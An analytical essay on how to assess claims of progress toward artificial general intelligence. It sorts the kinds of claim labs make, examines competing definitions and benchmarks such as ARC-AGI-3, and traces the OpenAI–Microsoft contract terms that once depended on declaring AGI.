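# Assessing Claims of Progress Toward AGI

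## What labs claim when they say they are on the way to AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess, an AGI could do more or less any mental work that a person can. Several of the largest AI companies say that building it is their purpose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Milestone*, a page on its research site, that it believes its research "will eventually lead to artificial general intelligence", and it calls building a safe version its mission. Executives, investors and journalists therefore often discuss how far along the work is, in phrases such as "pre-AGI", "on the path to AGI" and "80 percent of the way".

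Claims to be on the way to AGI are hard to judge because people disagree about what AGI is and nobody has a way to measure the distance to it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI, write that "there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward it" and that this ambiguity contributes to subjective claims. Still, some claims have much better support than others, and an assessor can start to find out which by identifying the kind of claim being made.

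### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". His paper dealt with military automation and the risks of new technology, and hardly anyone noticed the term, which went unused for eight years, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

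Meanwhile, a few researchers had coined the term independently. In 2001 they were planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence, which had been the field's goal in 1956. They wanted a new term because "artificial intelligence" had come to include narrower software such as spam filters. They rejected "real AI" as a title, and nobody liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list, partly because the initials were easy to say, and Ben Goertzel used it for the book. Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that the term was his. Legg recalls that people there didn't know who he was.

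The two early definitions differ enough that a machine could meet one and not the other. Gubrud's depends mostly on where people could put the machine to work. The definition in Goertzel's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created.

For years this hardly mattered, because few people were listening. The early enthusiasts had come through the AI winter of the 1990s, a slump in funding and interest when people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about real thinking machines, as Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Then the enthusiasts, or people who had read them, started companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. OpenAI defined AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans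 at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, finds the term too "religious" and prefers "powerful AI", as Jasmine Sun notes in *agi (disambiguation)*.

Sun concludes that AGI is better understood as "an ambition and an aspiration" than as a concrete technical milestone. That seems to describe how people inside the labs use the word. But the labs also attach percentages and dates to AGI, and those claims can be wrong.

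### August and September 2026

The densest run of such statements came within two weeks, around the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It began on 26 August, when TIME published *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which contains interviews with OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI押注Astra* (董), a Chinese report on the interviews, presents their answers together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company had covered "80%" of the path to AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI, and admitted that it was not quite there yet. Greg Brockman, the president, said that in two years people might look back on this as the moment AGI was born. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* describes the system in Altman's forecast slightly differently, as one "the company would call AGI".

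Chen and Brockman may mean different things by "80 percent". The Chinese report directly quotes only the figure from Chen, without an explanation. Brockman had given the same number earlier, while Elon Musk and Altman were fighting over OpenAI in court. Techyes' short news post *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* quotes him as explaining that the models are smart and capable "but they're not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them. Brockman's remaining 20 percent thus seems to be connection and adoption, while Chen may have meant something else, such as research still to do.

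Brockman went further at the launch briefing on 3 September, telling reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but he hedged a good deal before that. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account from The New Stack in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

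Altman had backed down in the same way before. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later said he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", since many medium-sized breakthroughs were still to come. Both remarks are in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also said more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were behind the model and 400,000 more were on the way. It was his second such announcement of the year, and TechSpot (2026) remarks that he sounded like a man selling chips both times. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want a test before believing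 it. Huang had been more careful on an earnings call less than two weeks earlier, when he said that "for many tasks" one could say AGI was here, and that the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence is, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

People who mean different things by "AGI" will go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived whatever the machines do, so their disagreement tells us very little about a system such as Astra. The 虎嗅网 essay overlooks this when it points to the three different answers OpenAI's own executives gave and concludes that nobody has reached AGI, since the argument would be over if anyone had. Musser found the same kind of disagreement among people who have thought about AGI for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because one could ask them to do an open-ended range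 of things. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

### Six kinds of claim

The executives' answers differ partly because they address different questions. Chen spoke about the distance to AGI, Altman about a date for it, and Huang about its arrival. Good evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another. The table covers these three kinds of claim and three weaker-sounding kinds that labs use more often. Its examples include two statements not yet introduced. In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research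 intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker asserts | Dated example | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | We are working toward this goal | OpenAI, 6 September 2026: "We aim to safely build an automated AI researcher" | Plans, staff and spending that fit the aim |
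| Direction claim | Our current work leads to the goal | Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | Reasons to think that present methods will carry on improving as far as the goal, with no essential ingredient missing |
| Stage claim | We are at this point in a sequence that ends at the goal | OpenAI, 6 September 2026: the "research intern" is here, the automated researcher comes next | A sequence fixed in advance, a test for each stage, and a reason to think that the last stage is the goal |
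| Distance claim | This much of the way is done | Chen, August 2026: "80%" of the path | A defined start and end, and a unit that means the same thing all the way along |
| Dated forecast | We will reach the goal by this date | Altman, August 2026: an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year | A public criterion set beforehand, a stated probability, and the forecaster's past record |
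| Arrival claim | We have reached the goal | Huang, 6 September 2026: "AGI has arrived" | A definition stated first, then results that cover all of it and that outsiders can check |

A statement of intent is easy to support, because a company can sincerely intend to build AGI, and spend billions on it, even if its methods can never produce AGI. The example in the table concerns an automated researcher, a nearer aim than AGI, but the same reasoning applies. Readers can be misled when a statement of intent appears beside a claim about where the research is heading. On OpenAI's page, the first sentence predicts that the research will lead to AGI and the second gives the mission, and a quick reader comes away from the two thinking that the company is making progress toward AGI.

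Claims to be on the way to AGI are stronger than they sound. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from spring 2026, Brockman discussed how far text models could go and said that the company had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". He added that much better models were coming that year. Better models are evidence of improvement, but whether the improvement will continue all the way to AGI is a separate question, which Brockman treated as settled when he said "definitively".

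Of the six examples, the "research intern" claim is the strongest. OpenAI announced the goal a year ahead, set a deadline, and defines the term. But the company did its own measuring, and the sequence leads to an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would need a further argument to connect it to AGI. The label "pre-AGI" is also a claim about a stage, but it comes with no list of stages and no test, and probably no one can know that a stage is pre-AGI until AGI has been reached.

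It is unclear what Chen's 80 percent measures. If Chen meant time, the figure implies a date. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so by August 2026 it had been at work for 10.7 years. If that is 80 percent of the total, the work will take about 13.4 years and AGI will arrive in spring 2029. But in the same set of interviews, Altman expected AGI within about four months. Either the two disagree, or Chen was measuring something other than time, perhaps tasks or research problems solved. Without knowing what Chen was measuring, nobody can say what would raise the figure to 81 percent.

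Altman's forecast has a date, which is to his credit, but it doesn't specify an event that outsiders could observe. He predicts that OpenAI will have a system internally that he, or the company, would call AGI. Even if he is entirely sincere, he could decide for himself when the forecast had come true.

Brockman's "AGI era" remark is hard to classify. Reporters took it as a claim that AGI has arrived, and his stated personal belief is such a claim. But the fuller sentence, quoted by Information Age, is that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is a remark about a feeling. By the time he spoke of the "mission concept", he was close to stating an intent. Within one briefing, the claim moved from the bottom row of the table to the top, while the headlines kept the arrival claim. An assessor who meets a statement like this should record both the version that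 was widely reported and the version the speaker defended under questioning, and ask for evidence for the first if the company keeps using it.

### Benchmarks, proxy measures and harnesses

For the more ambitious kinds of claim, much of the evidence that labs offer comes from tests, and three terms come up constantly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a few keys to press and no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the number of moves needed can rise from five on the first to fifty on the sixth. The score depends on how efficiently the agent plays as well as whether it wins. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the benchmark. He reports that Astra beat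 the human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of levels and so reached "human parity on the benchmark".

The last three words of that quotation matter. Skill at grid games is useful only as a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly, much as an exam mark stands in for knowing a subject. The goal here is the ability to learn something new quickly, and a model can match people at the games while remaining well behind them in that ability. Learning quickly is part of AGI on most definitions, but the whole of it on very few. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

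A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test and gives it tools, memory and a way to act. It can change the score enormously. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its AVO system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Nvidia had not altered the model, which had scored 30.16 percent without AVO. As 新智元 explains, the harness added a memory that survives when the model's working space fills up, and a supervisor program that detects when the agent is repeating itself and pushes it toward a different strategy. About three hours after the announcement, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that 100 percent on the public demonstration games is not 100 percent on the benchmark. If the two scores came from different sets of games, some of the gain did not come from the harness. But other cases also suggest that harnesses affect scores.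 The 虎嗅网 essay, for example, reports that Astra's score on one set of problems varied by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

Burnell and colleagues argue that testers should examine the model together with its harness, because people use the whole system, companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a score for the model alone would be a less and less useful guide to what the product can do. They admit the uncomfortable result that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, like a person who picks up a calculator. A score therefore belongs to a model in a particular harness on a particular set of tasks, and a claim that leaves out the harness or the tasks is incomplete.

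### The order of steps

Once an assessor knows which kind of claim is in front of them, the rest of the work goes in this order:

1. Fix the goal. Write down which definition of AGI the speaker means and what would count as reaching it.
2. Choose a measure, and work out how a result on it would translate into a distance, if it translates at all.
3. Check that the measure tracks the goal and not something easier, such as familiarity with the test.
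4. Ask whether the current line of work leads to the goal or only to better scores.
5. Set dates and milestones, meaning intermediate results that someone defines in advance and others can check, and grade them when they fall due.
6. Choose words that claim as much as the first five steps support, with an eye to what the public will hear.

Few claims need all six steps. A statement of intent needs a clear goal and careful wording, but can skip most of the steps in between. A claim about distance to AGI can skip very few. The order matters because a later step cannot fix a problem in an earlier one. Chen's 80 percent already has a problem at the first step, since OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", while Brockman, who gave the same figure, was talking about connecting the models to the world. Better benchmarks won't help until someone at the company says which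 of these the hundred percent refers to.

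## Deciding what would count as reaching the goal

Whoever sets the goal can choose one that is easier to work with. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan offered a way to sort goals in *Science and Values* (1984), a book about how scientists can argue rationally over their aims as well as their theories. He held that rational people look for effective means to their ends, so a goal that doesn't help them choose means is a bad one. He called such goals "utopian". Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, quotes the three ways Laudan thought a goal could be utopian and disputes each of them.

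### Laudan's three defects

A goal is "demonstrably utopian" when logic or the laws of nature rule it out. AGI passes this part of the test on most definitions. Human beings have the full breadth of human ability, so no law of nature forbids a physical system from having it, and nobody has shown that the system must be made of living cells. AGI would fail if "general" were read more literally, as able to solve every well-defined problem, which isn't what the labs mean. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. *Epistemic Values in Science*, another paper on Laudan, calls this first charge "completely sound" but very limited in scope, since science can't demonstrate much about goals.

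Laudan calls a goal "semantically utopian" when the people pursuing it cannot say clearly what it is. His examples were simplicity and elegance, which scientists praise but rarely define. He added that such goals may be imprecise, ambiguous or both, and AGI is both. It is ambiguous because it has several definitions, which a speaker can fix in one sentence by choosing one. It is imprecise because each definition has unclear boundaries (how much work is "most" work?), and fixing that requires deciding where to draw a line. According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), Sam Altman was still calling AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing. He thereby conceded Laudan's charge about the goal in his own company's mission. The company need not change its goal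 as a result, because, as *Epistemic Values in Science* points out, the charge of vagueness supports a demand for clarification more than a criticism of substance.

The third defect is the most serious for AGI as a goal. A goal is "epistemically utopian" when people can define it but have no criterion for telling when they have reached it. Most people understand the phrase "an AI that can do any mental work a competent adult can do", but nobody can test an AI on every such task, and success on a thousand of them doesn't guarantee success on the next. We rarely worry about this with people, because we know from long experience that someone who can write a good legal brief can also work out which of two meetings to attend. Our experience with AI systems doesn't justify the same inference.

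Laudan thought it irrational to adopt a goal "whose realization we could not recognize even if we had achieved it". Cíntora replies that Laudan conflated two kinds of impossible goal. Some can be neither reached nor approached, and perhaps it is irrational to pursue those. Others, such as social justice or the whole truth about a subject, may be out of reach, but we can still get closer to them. Giving up on these because we can't fully reach them would be "akin to a tantrum". Cíntora also asks whether Laudan's criterion for recognizing success must be infallible or accepted by everyone in the field. Laudan counted truth as epistemically utopian, so he must have wanted a very strict criterion, and one that makes the search for truth irrational is probably too strict for AI research as well.

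Cíntora adds that one can approach an obscure goal by eliminating what it clearly is not, as a person might pursue wisdom by avoiding foolishness. Similarly, an AI lab can list tasks that people do easily and its models do badly, improve the models on those tasks, and draw up a new list, without knowing what the end of the process would look like.

I think... 

Cíntora's reply entitles a researcher to say that we are nearer to the goal than we were last year, but only if the researcher can tell nearer from farther. When the goal is made of many abilities, that is sometimes easy and sometimes impossible. If a new model is at least as good as the old one at everything and better at something, it is nearer on any sensible definition. But if it gains 10 points in mathematics and loses 5 in office work, whether it is nearer depends on how the definition weights the two. If mathematics has weight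 *w* and office work has weight 1 − *w*, the new model is nearer only if 10*w* is greater than 5(1 − *w*), so mathematics must count for more than a third of the total.

The reply also justifies only the pursuit of a goal. Someone who defends social justice as an ideal that we can approach but never recognisably reach cannot also announce that we have reached it. Greg Brockman's "spiritual concept" can likewise inspire research without supporting a claim that the goal has been reached.

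### What the main definitions let an observer check

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As 吴 notes, such a system must do a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely by itself. The system doesn't need consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. This makes the definition fairly easy to check from outside, because people can inspect and price the products of work.

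The word "most" in the Charter's definition is ambiguous. An observer could count occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and each count would give a different answer. The Charter also doesn't exclude manual work, but Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. A system that has no robot body and only matches human performance could meet Fortune's version and fall well short of the Charter's. The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. Once software does a job for almost nothing, the job may stop counting as economically valuable, so the share of valuable work that machines do could stay flat while their abilities grow.

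*A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks whether a machine matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, organised by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. It tests the abilities separately because a machine can pass a general task by a "compensatory strategy", using a strength to cover for a weakness. For instance, a model with an enormous store of facts might recall an answer that a person would have to reason out. The paper also sets the required score, 100 percent, before anyone runs the tests. That makes its definition the easiest of the main ones to check, although a system could meet it and still be unable to do a job.

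François Chollet defines a system as intelligent to the extent that it learns new skills efficiently, and gives much less weight to what it can already do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the benchmark measures this efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, whereas most tests of efficiency count computing costs. The number of actions shows how much experience of an unfamiliar game the system needed before it could win, so an observer can compare how efficiently different systems and people learn. The definition is less helpful for deciding whether a system has reached AGI, because it doesn't settle how efficiently the system must learn, or over how wide a range of subjects.

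The broadest option is to require the full range of human cognitive abilities, which Burnell and colleagues divide into ten faculties. This is closest to what most people mean by AGI, but it is also the hardest to check because of the gaps Burnell and colleagues found in the available tests.

| Definition | What an observer can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | The quality, cost and independence of finished work | Which work counts, and how to weigh it |
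| Matches a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | Results on tests designed for people, ability by ability | Whether the results carry over to real work |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | How much experience the system needs in an unfamiliar setting | How efficient it must be, and across what range |
| Covers the full range of human cognition (Burnell and colleagues) | Results for each faculty that has a good test | The faculties that lack one |

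All four also require deciding which humans to compare machines with. An earlier DeepMind paper, from 2023, uses people who are skilled at the task. Todd defends that choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers don't hire people at random. The paper's 2025 update still placed AI below its "competent" level by that standard, meaning below the median skilled person. A test against randomly chosen people would be much easier to pass, since most people are bad at most specialised work.

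Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains why these differences used to seem harmless. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities are "highly jagged", very strong at some tasks and weak at others, so it could meet one definition years before another. Toner points out that serious people said AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She concludes that expecting everyone to know AGI when they see it "is patently not working".

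### GPT-6 Astra under several definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good example of this unevenness. On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* in response to claims by Jensen Huang and Brockman. The paper notes that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It then compares Astra's results against the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game onward.

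Astra does best under Chollet's definition, because it played more efficiently than the human baseline on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. Its overall score was 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. 吴 argues that both figures are real, but that the lower one is closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one to that of a specially tuned system. Even so, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is one part of AGI.

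OpenAI's Charter gives a less flattering picture. The AGI Society lists these scores, as OpenAI reported them:

- 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, made up of complex professional tasks
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office processes

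In 吴's reading of the results, Astra approaches or beats people where the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but often fails where procedures are long and aims are vague. Much paid work has long procedures and vague aims. Still, a score of 41.4 percent doesn't prove that people do better, because that depends on how many of the same tasks a competent office worker would finish. The results don't prove the Charter's claim, and they make it look doubtful. Bauschard (2026) reached a similar view the day after the launch in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, which found no evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work and called it "proto-AGI".

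The well-educated-adult standard needs a result for every ability in the battery. The framework is designed so that Astra's mathematical ability can't make up for a gap elsewhere. The AGI Society notes that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra, so whether it qualified was still open, both under this definition and under the one based on the full range of human cognition. The Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the first two tests in its comparison: the imitation game, which tests for humanlike conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot account for.

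Assessors must also decide which system they are judging. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison. The Society rightly counts this as evidence about what OpenAI can build, and warns against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems.

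Sceptics also have to commit to a definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the industry, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success on eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that Marcus had already helped to develop a definition of AGI, and that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester considers Astra a mediocre AGI. Its complaint about shifting definitions is fair whether or not that verdict is right. Someone who accepts one definition in 2025 and argues from a harder one in 2026 should say so, and so should a company that switches to an easier one.

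### When money depended on the definition

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to care how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but OpenAI needed more money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to raise it would change the company's focus. Instead, it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so "pre-AGI" began as a label for technology that OpenAI planned to commercialize.

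The same announcement, written by Brockman, defined AGI differently from the Charter. An AGI would master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, like a tool with the combined skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". It is not obvious which definition is harder to meet. Few people are world experts in more than one or two fields, so a machine that mastered five might meet the 2019 definition and still be useless for most jobs.

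VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had "attained AGI". Any such system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, "which only apply to pre-AGI technology". This arrangement gave the board no test to apply, and it left the decision to the party that stood to gain from it. Fortune describes the power to declare AGI as possible leverage for OpenAI, and says that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. *Our structure*, the page where OpenAI now describes its governance, does not mention this role for the board.

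OpenAI and Microsoft apparently wanted a firmer definition. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This account rests on documents that The Information saw. Neither company included the threshold in its public announcements of the partnership, and OpenAI (2024) still gave the Charter's definition in a post that same month.

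A profit threshold is better than a board's opinion in one respect, because accountants can count profits. But the reported clause depended on the *ability* to generate them, which somebody would still have had to estimate. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with a large market, and a very general system might earn much less if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The clause defined when investors would have received a sufficient return, which is reasonable in a contract, but it used the name of a scientific goal for that point.

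The next version appeared on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things hung on the panel's verdict:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.
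- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to the models, would last until AGI.

Other rights no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement did not give the definition that the experts would apply. Four months later, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said only that the contractual definition and the process were "unchanged".

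Meanwhile, executives at both companies were playing down the term. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before signing a deal that relied on it.

The amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced removed the trigger on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and both The Decoder's report and Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch said the same.

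According to The Information, as The Decoder relates, OpenAI and Microsoft reopened their contract because OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might breach the existing terms. Their giving up on a definition of AGI therefore doesn't show that AGI cannot be defined. Still, they had years to write a definition they could both accept, and large sums at stake. To decide whether AGI had been reached, they tried relying on a board, reportedly a profit figure, and a panel of experts, before finally replacing the test with fixed dates, which are unambiguous.

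### Whether to drop the goal

Some researchers think the whole field should make that choice and stop using AGI as a goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for this in a 2025 position paper, *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They worry that the term creates an illusion of consensus about the field's aims. They also argue that talk of generality lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for and who should benefit from it. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead, and more kinds of people to help choose them.

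*AGI Is Not a Milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt whether a bomb had gone off, and its effects were immediate. They expect observers to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and its economic effects to depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, which may take decades. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would give nobody else a reason to act. When they wrote this, a declaration could still have changed Microsoft's rights, but only because two companies had agreed that it should. According to 吴, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point, even afterwards.

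In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. They question whether humans, the usual standard for generality, are really general, and they argue that AI should specialise. The first point is a good objection to the word "general", but a weaker objection to the goal of matching human breadth, because a machine could match that breadth whether or not it counts as general. Whether specialised systems would be more useful is a separate and perhaps more important question.

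OpenAI has moved some way from treating AGI as a single finishing line. In the post of December 2024, it wrote that it had learned to think of its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Euronews (2026) reported that the company's principles of April 2026 gave AGI less emphasis. But a narrower target helps only if someone defines it in time. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set March 2028 as the date for a fully autonomous AI researcher and said that they would "define what that means" at that point. Until they define it, this goal has Laudan's third defect.

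In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered the critics by comparing the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no sharp boundary, but a driver can still clearly be heading toward it. Arguments about where it begins grow as the car gets close, but a driver setting out from Los Angeles doesn't need to decide whether the outlying towns count.

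This is a more practical form of Cíntora's reply. It works well against the claim that a vague goal can't guide anyone, but less well against Toner's point about jagged abilities. The towns around San Francisco are close together, so a driver who reaches one is near the rest. The definitions of AGI may be much farther apart. By September 2026 Astra had matched people at learning new grid games but completed well under half of the tasks on an office benchmark, and getting better at the games would not necessarily help with the office tasks. Louder arguments about the boundary are not good evidence of being close to it either, since companies also have more to gain from the term "AGI" than they did in 2019.

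How precisely a speaker must define AGI depends on the claim. To claim progress toward AGI, the speaker may only need to show that the work brings a system nearer under all the main definitions. To claim that a system has reached AGI, the speaker needs a single definition and must have decided what would meet it before seeing the results.

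## Turning test results into a distance from the goal

A driver who has covered 300 of the 380 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco is 79 percent of the way there. We can say this because the destination is fixed, every mile is the same length, and we are measuring only distance. Saying that AI is some percentage of the way to AGI also requires a fixed end point and steps of equal size. Because AGI consists of many different abilities, it also requires a rule for combining them into one number. A good definition of AGI supplies the end point, but usually not the equal steps or the rule.

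In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order, so the runner in second place may be one second or ten minutes behind the winner. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps, so the change from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the change from 20 to 30. But its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero. "Halfway" makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and two ends that people agree on.

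Test scores meet these conditions as counts of right answers, since zero means none and 100 means all, but they may not meet them as measures of ability. The last ten questions can be much harder than the first ten, and getting a machine to answer them can take more research than all the others did.

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page run by an AI consultant, measures progress as a percentage, but its steps are not equal. The figure was 94 percent in July 2025 and 98 percent in July 2026. The page defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human and has a body to act through. But it has no rule for how many points an advance adds, so the last two points could take a month or twenty years. When models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figure stayed at 94. It rose by a point for a DeepMind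 design that continues learning after training, and by another for a DeepMind robotics system that screwed in a light bulb on 36 percent of its attempts.

### Levels give an order

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up five levels for tracking its own progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which converse
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
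3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organization

OpenAI's executives believed they were on level one and close to level two, according to Quartz. The web address of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* still contains the words "a third of the way", which is roughly a number between one and two divided by five. This calculation treats the step from chatbots to reasoners as equal to the step from innovators to organizations, and nothing in the list supports that. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after Bloomberg's report, but this doesn't imply that the other three levels would take two months each.

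The levels also don't specify where AGI falls, a gap Goldman (2024) pointed out by asking where AGI was in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. Level two requires the problem-solving of someone with a doctorate, while level five requires more than any single person does. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI was nearly at AGI if it belongs at level two, but had barely started if it belongs at level five.

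Even the order of the levels is doubtful. OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which sounds like the work of an innovator. Level three, as Quartz describes it, requires agents that can act for a user over several days. A model might well solve an open problem before it could reliably do that.

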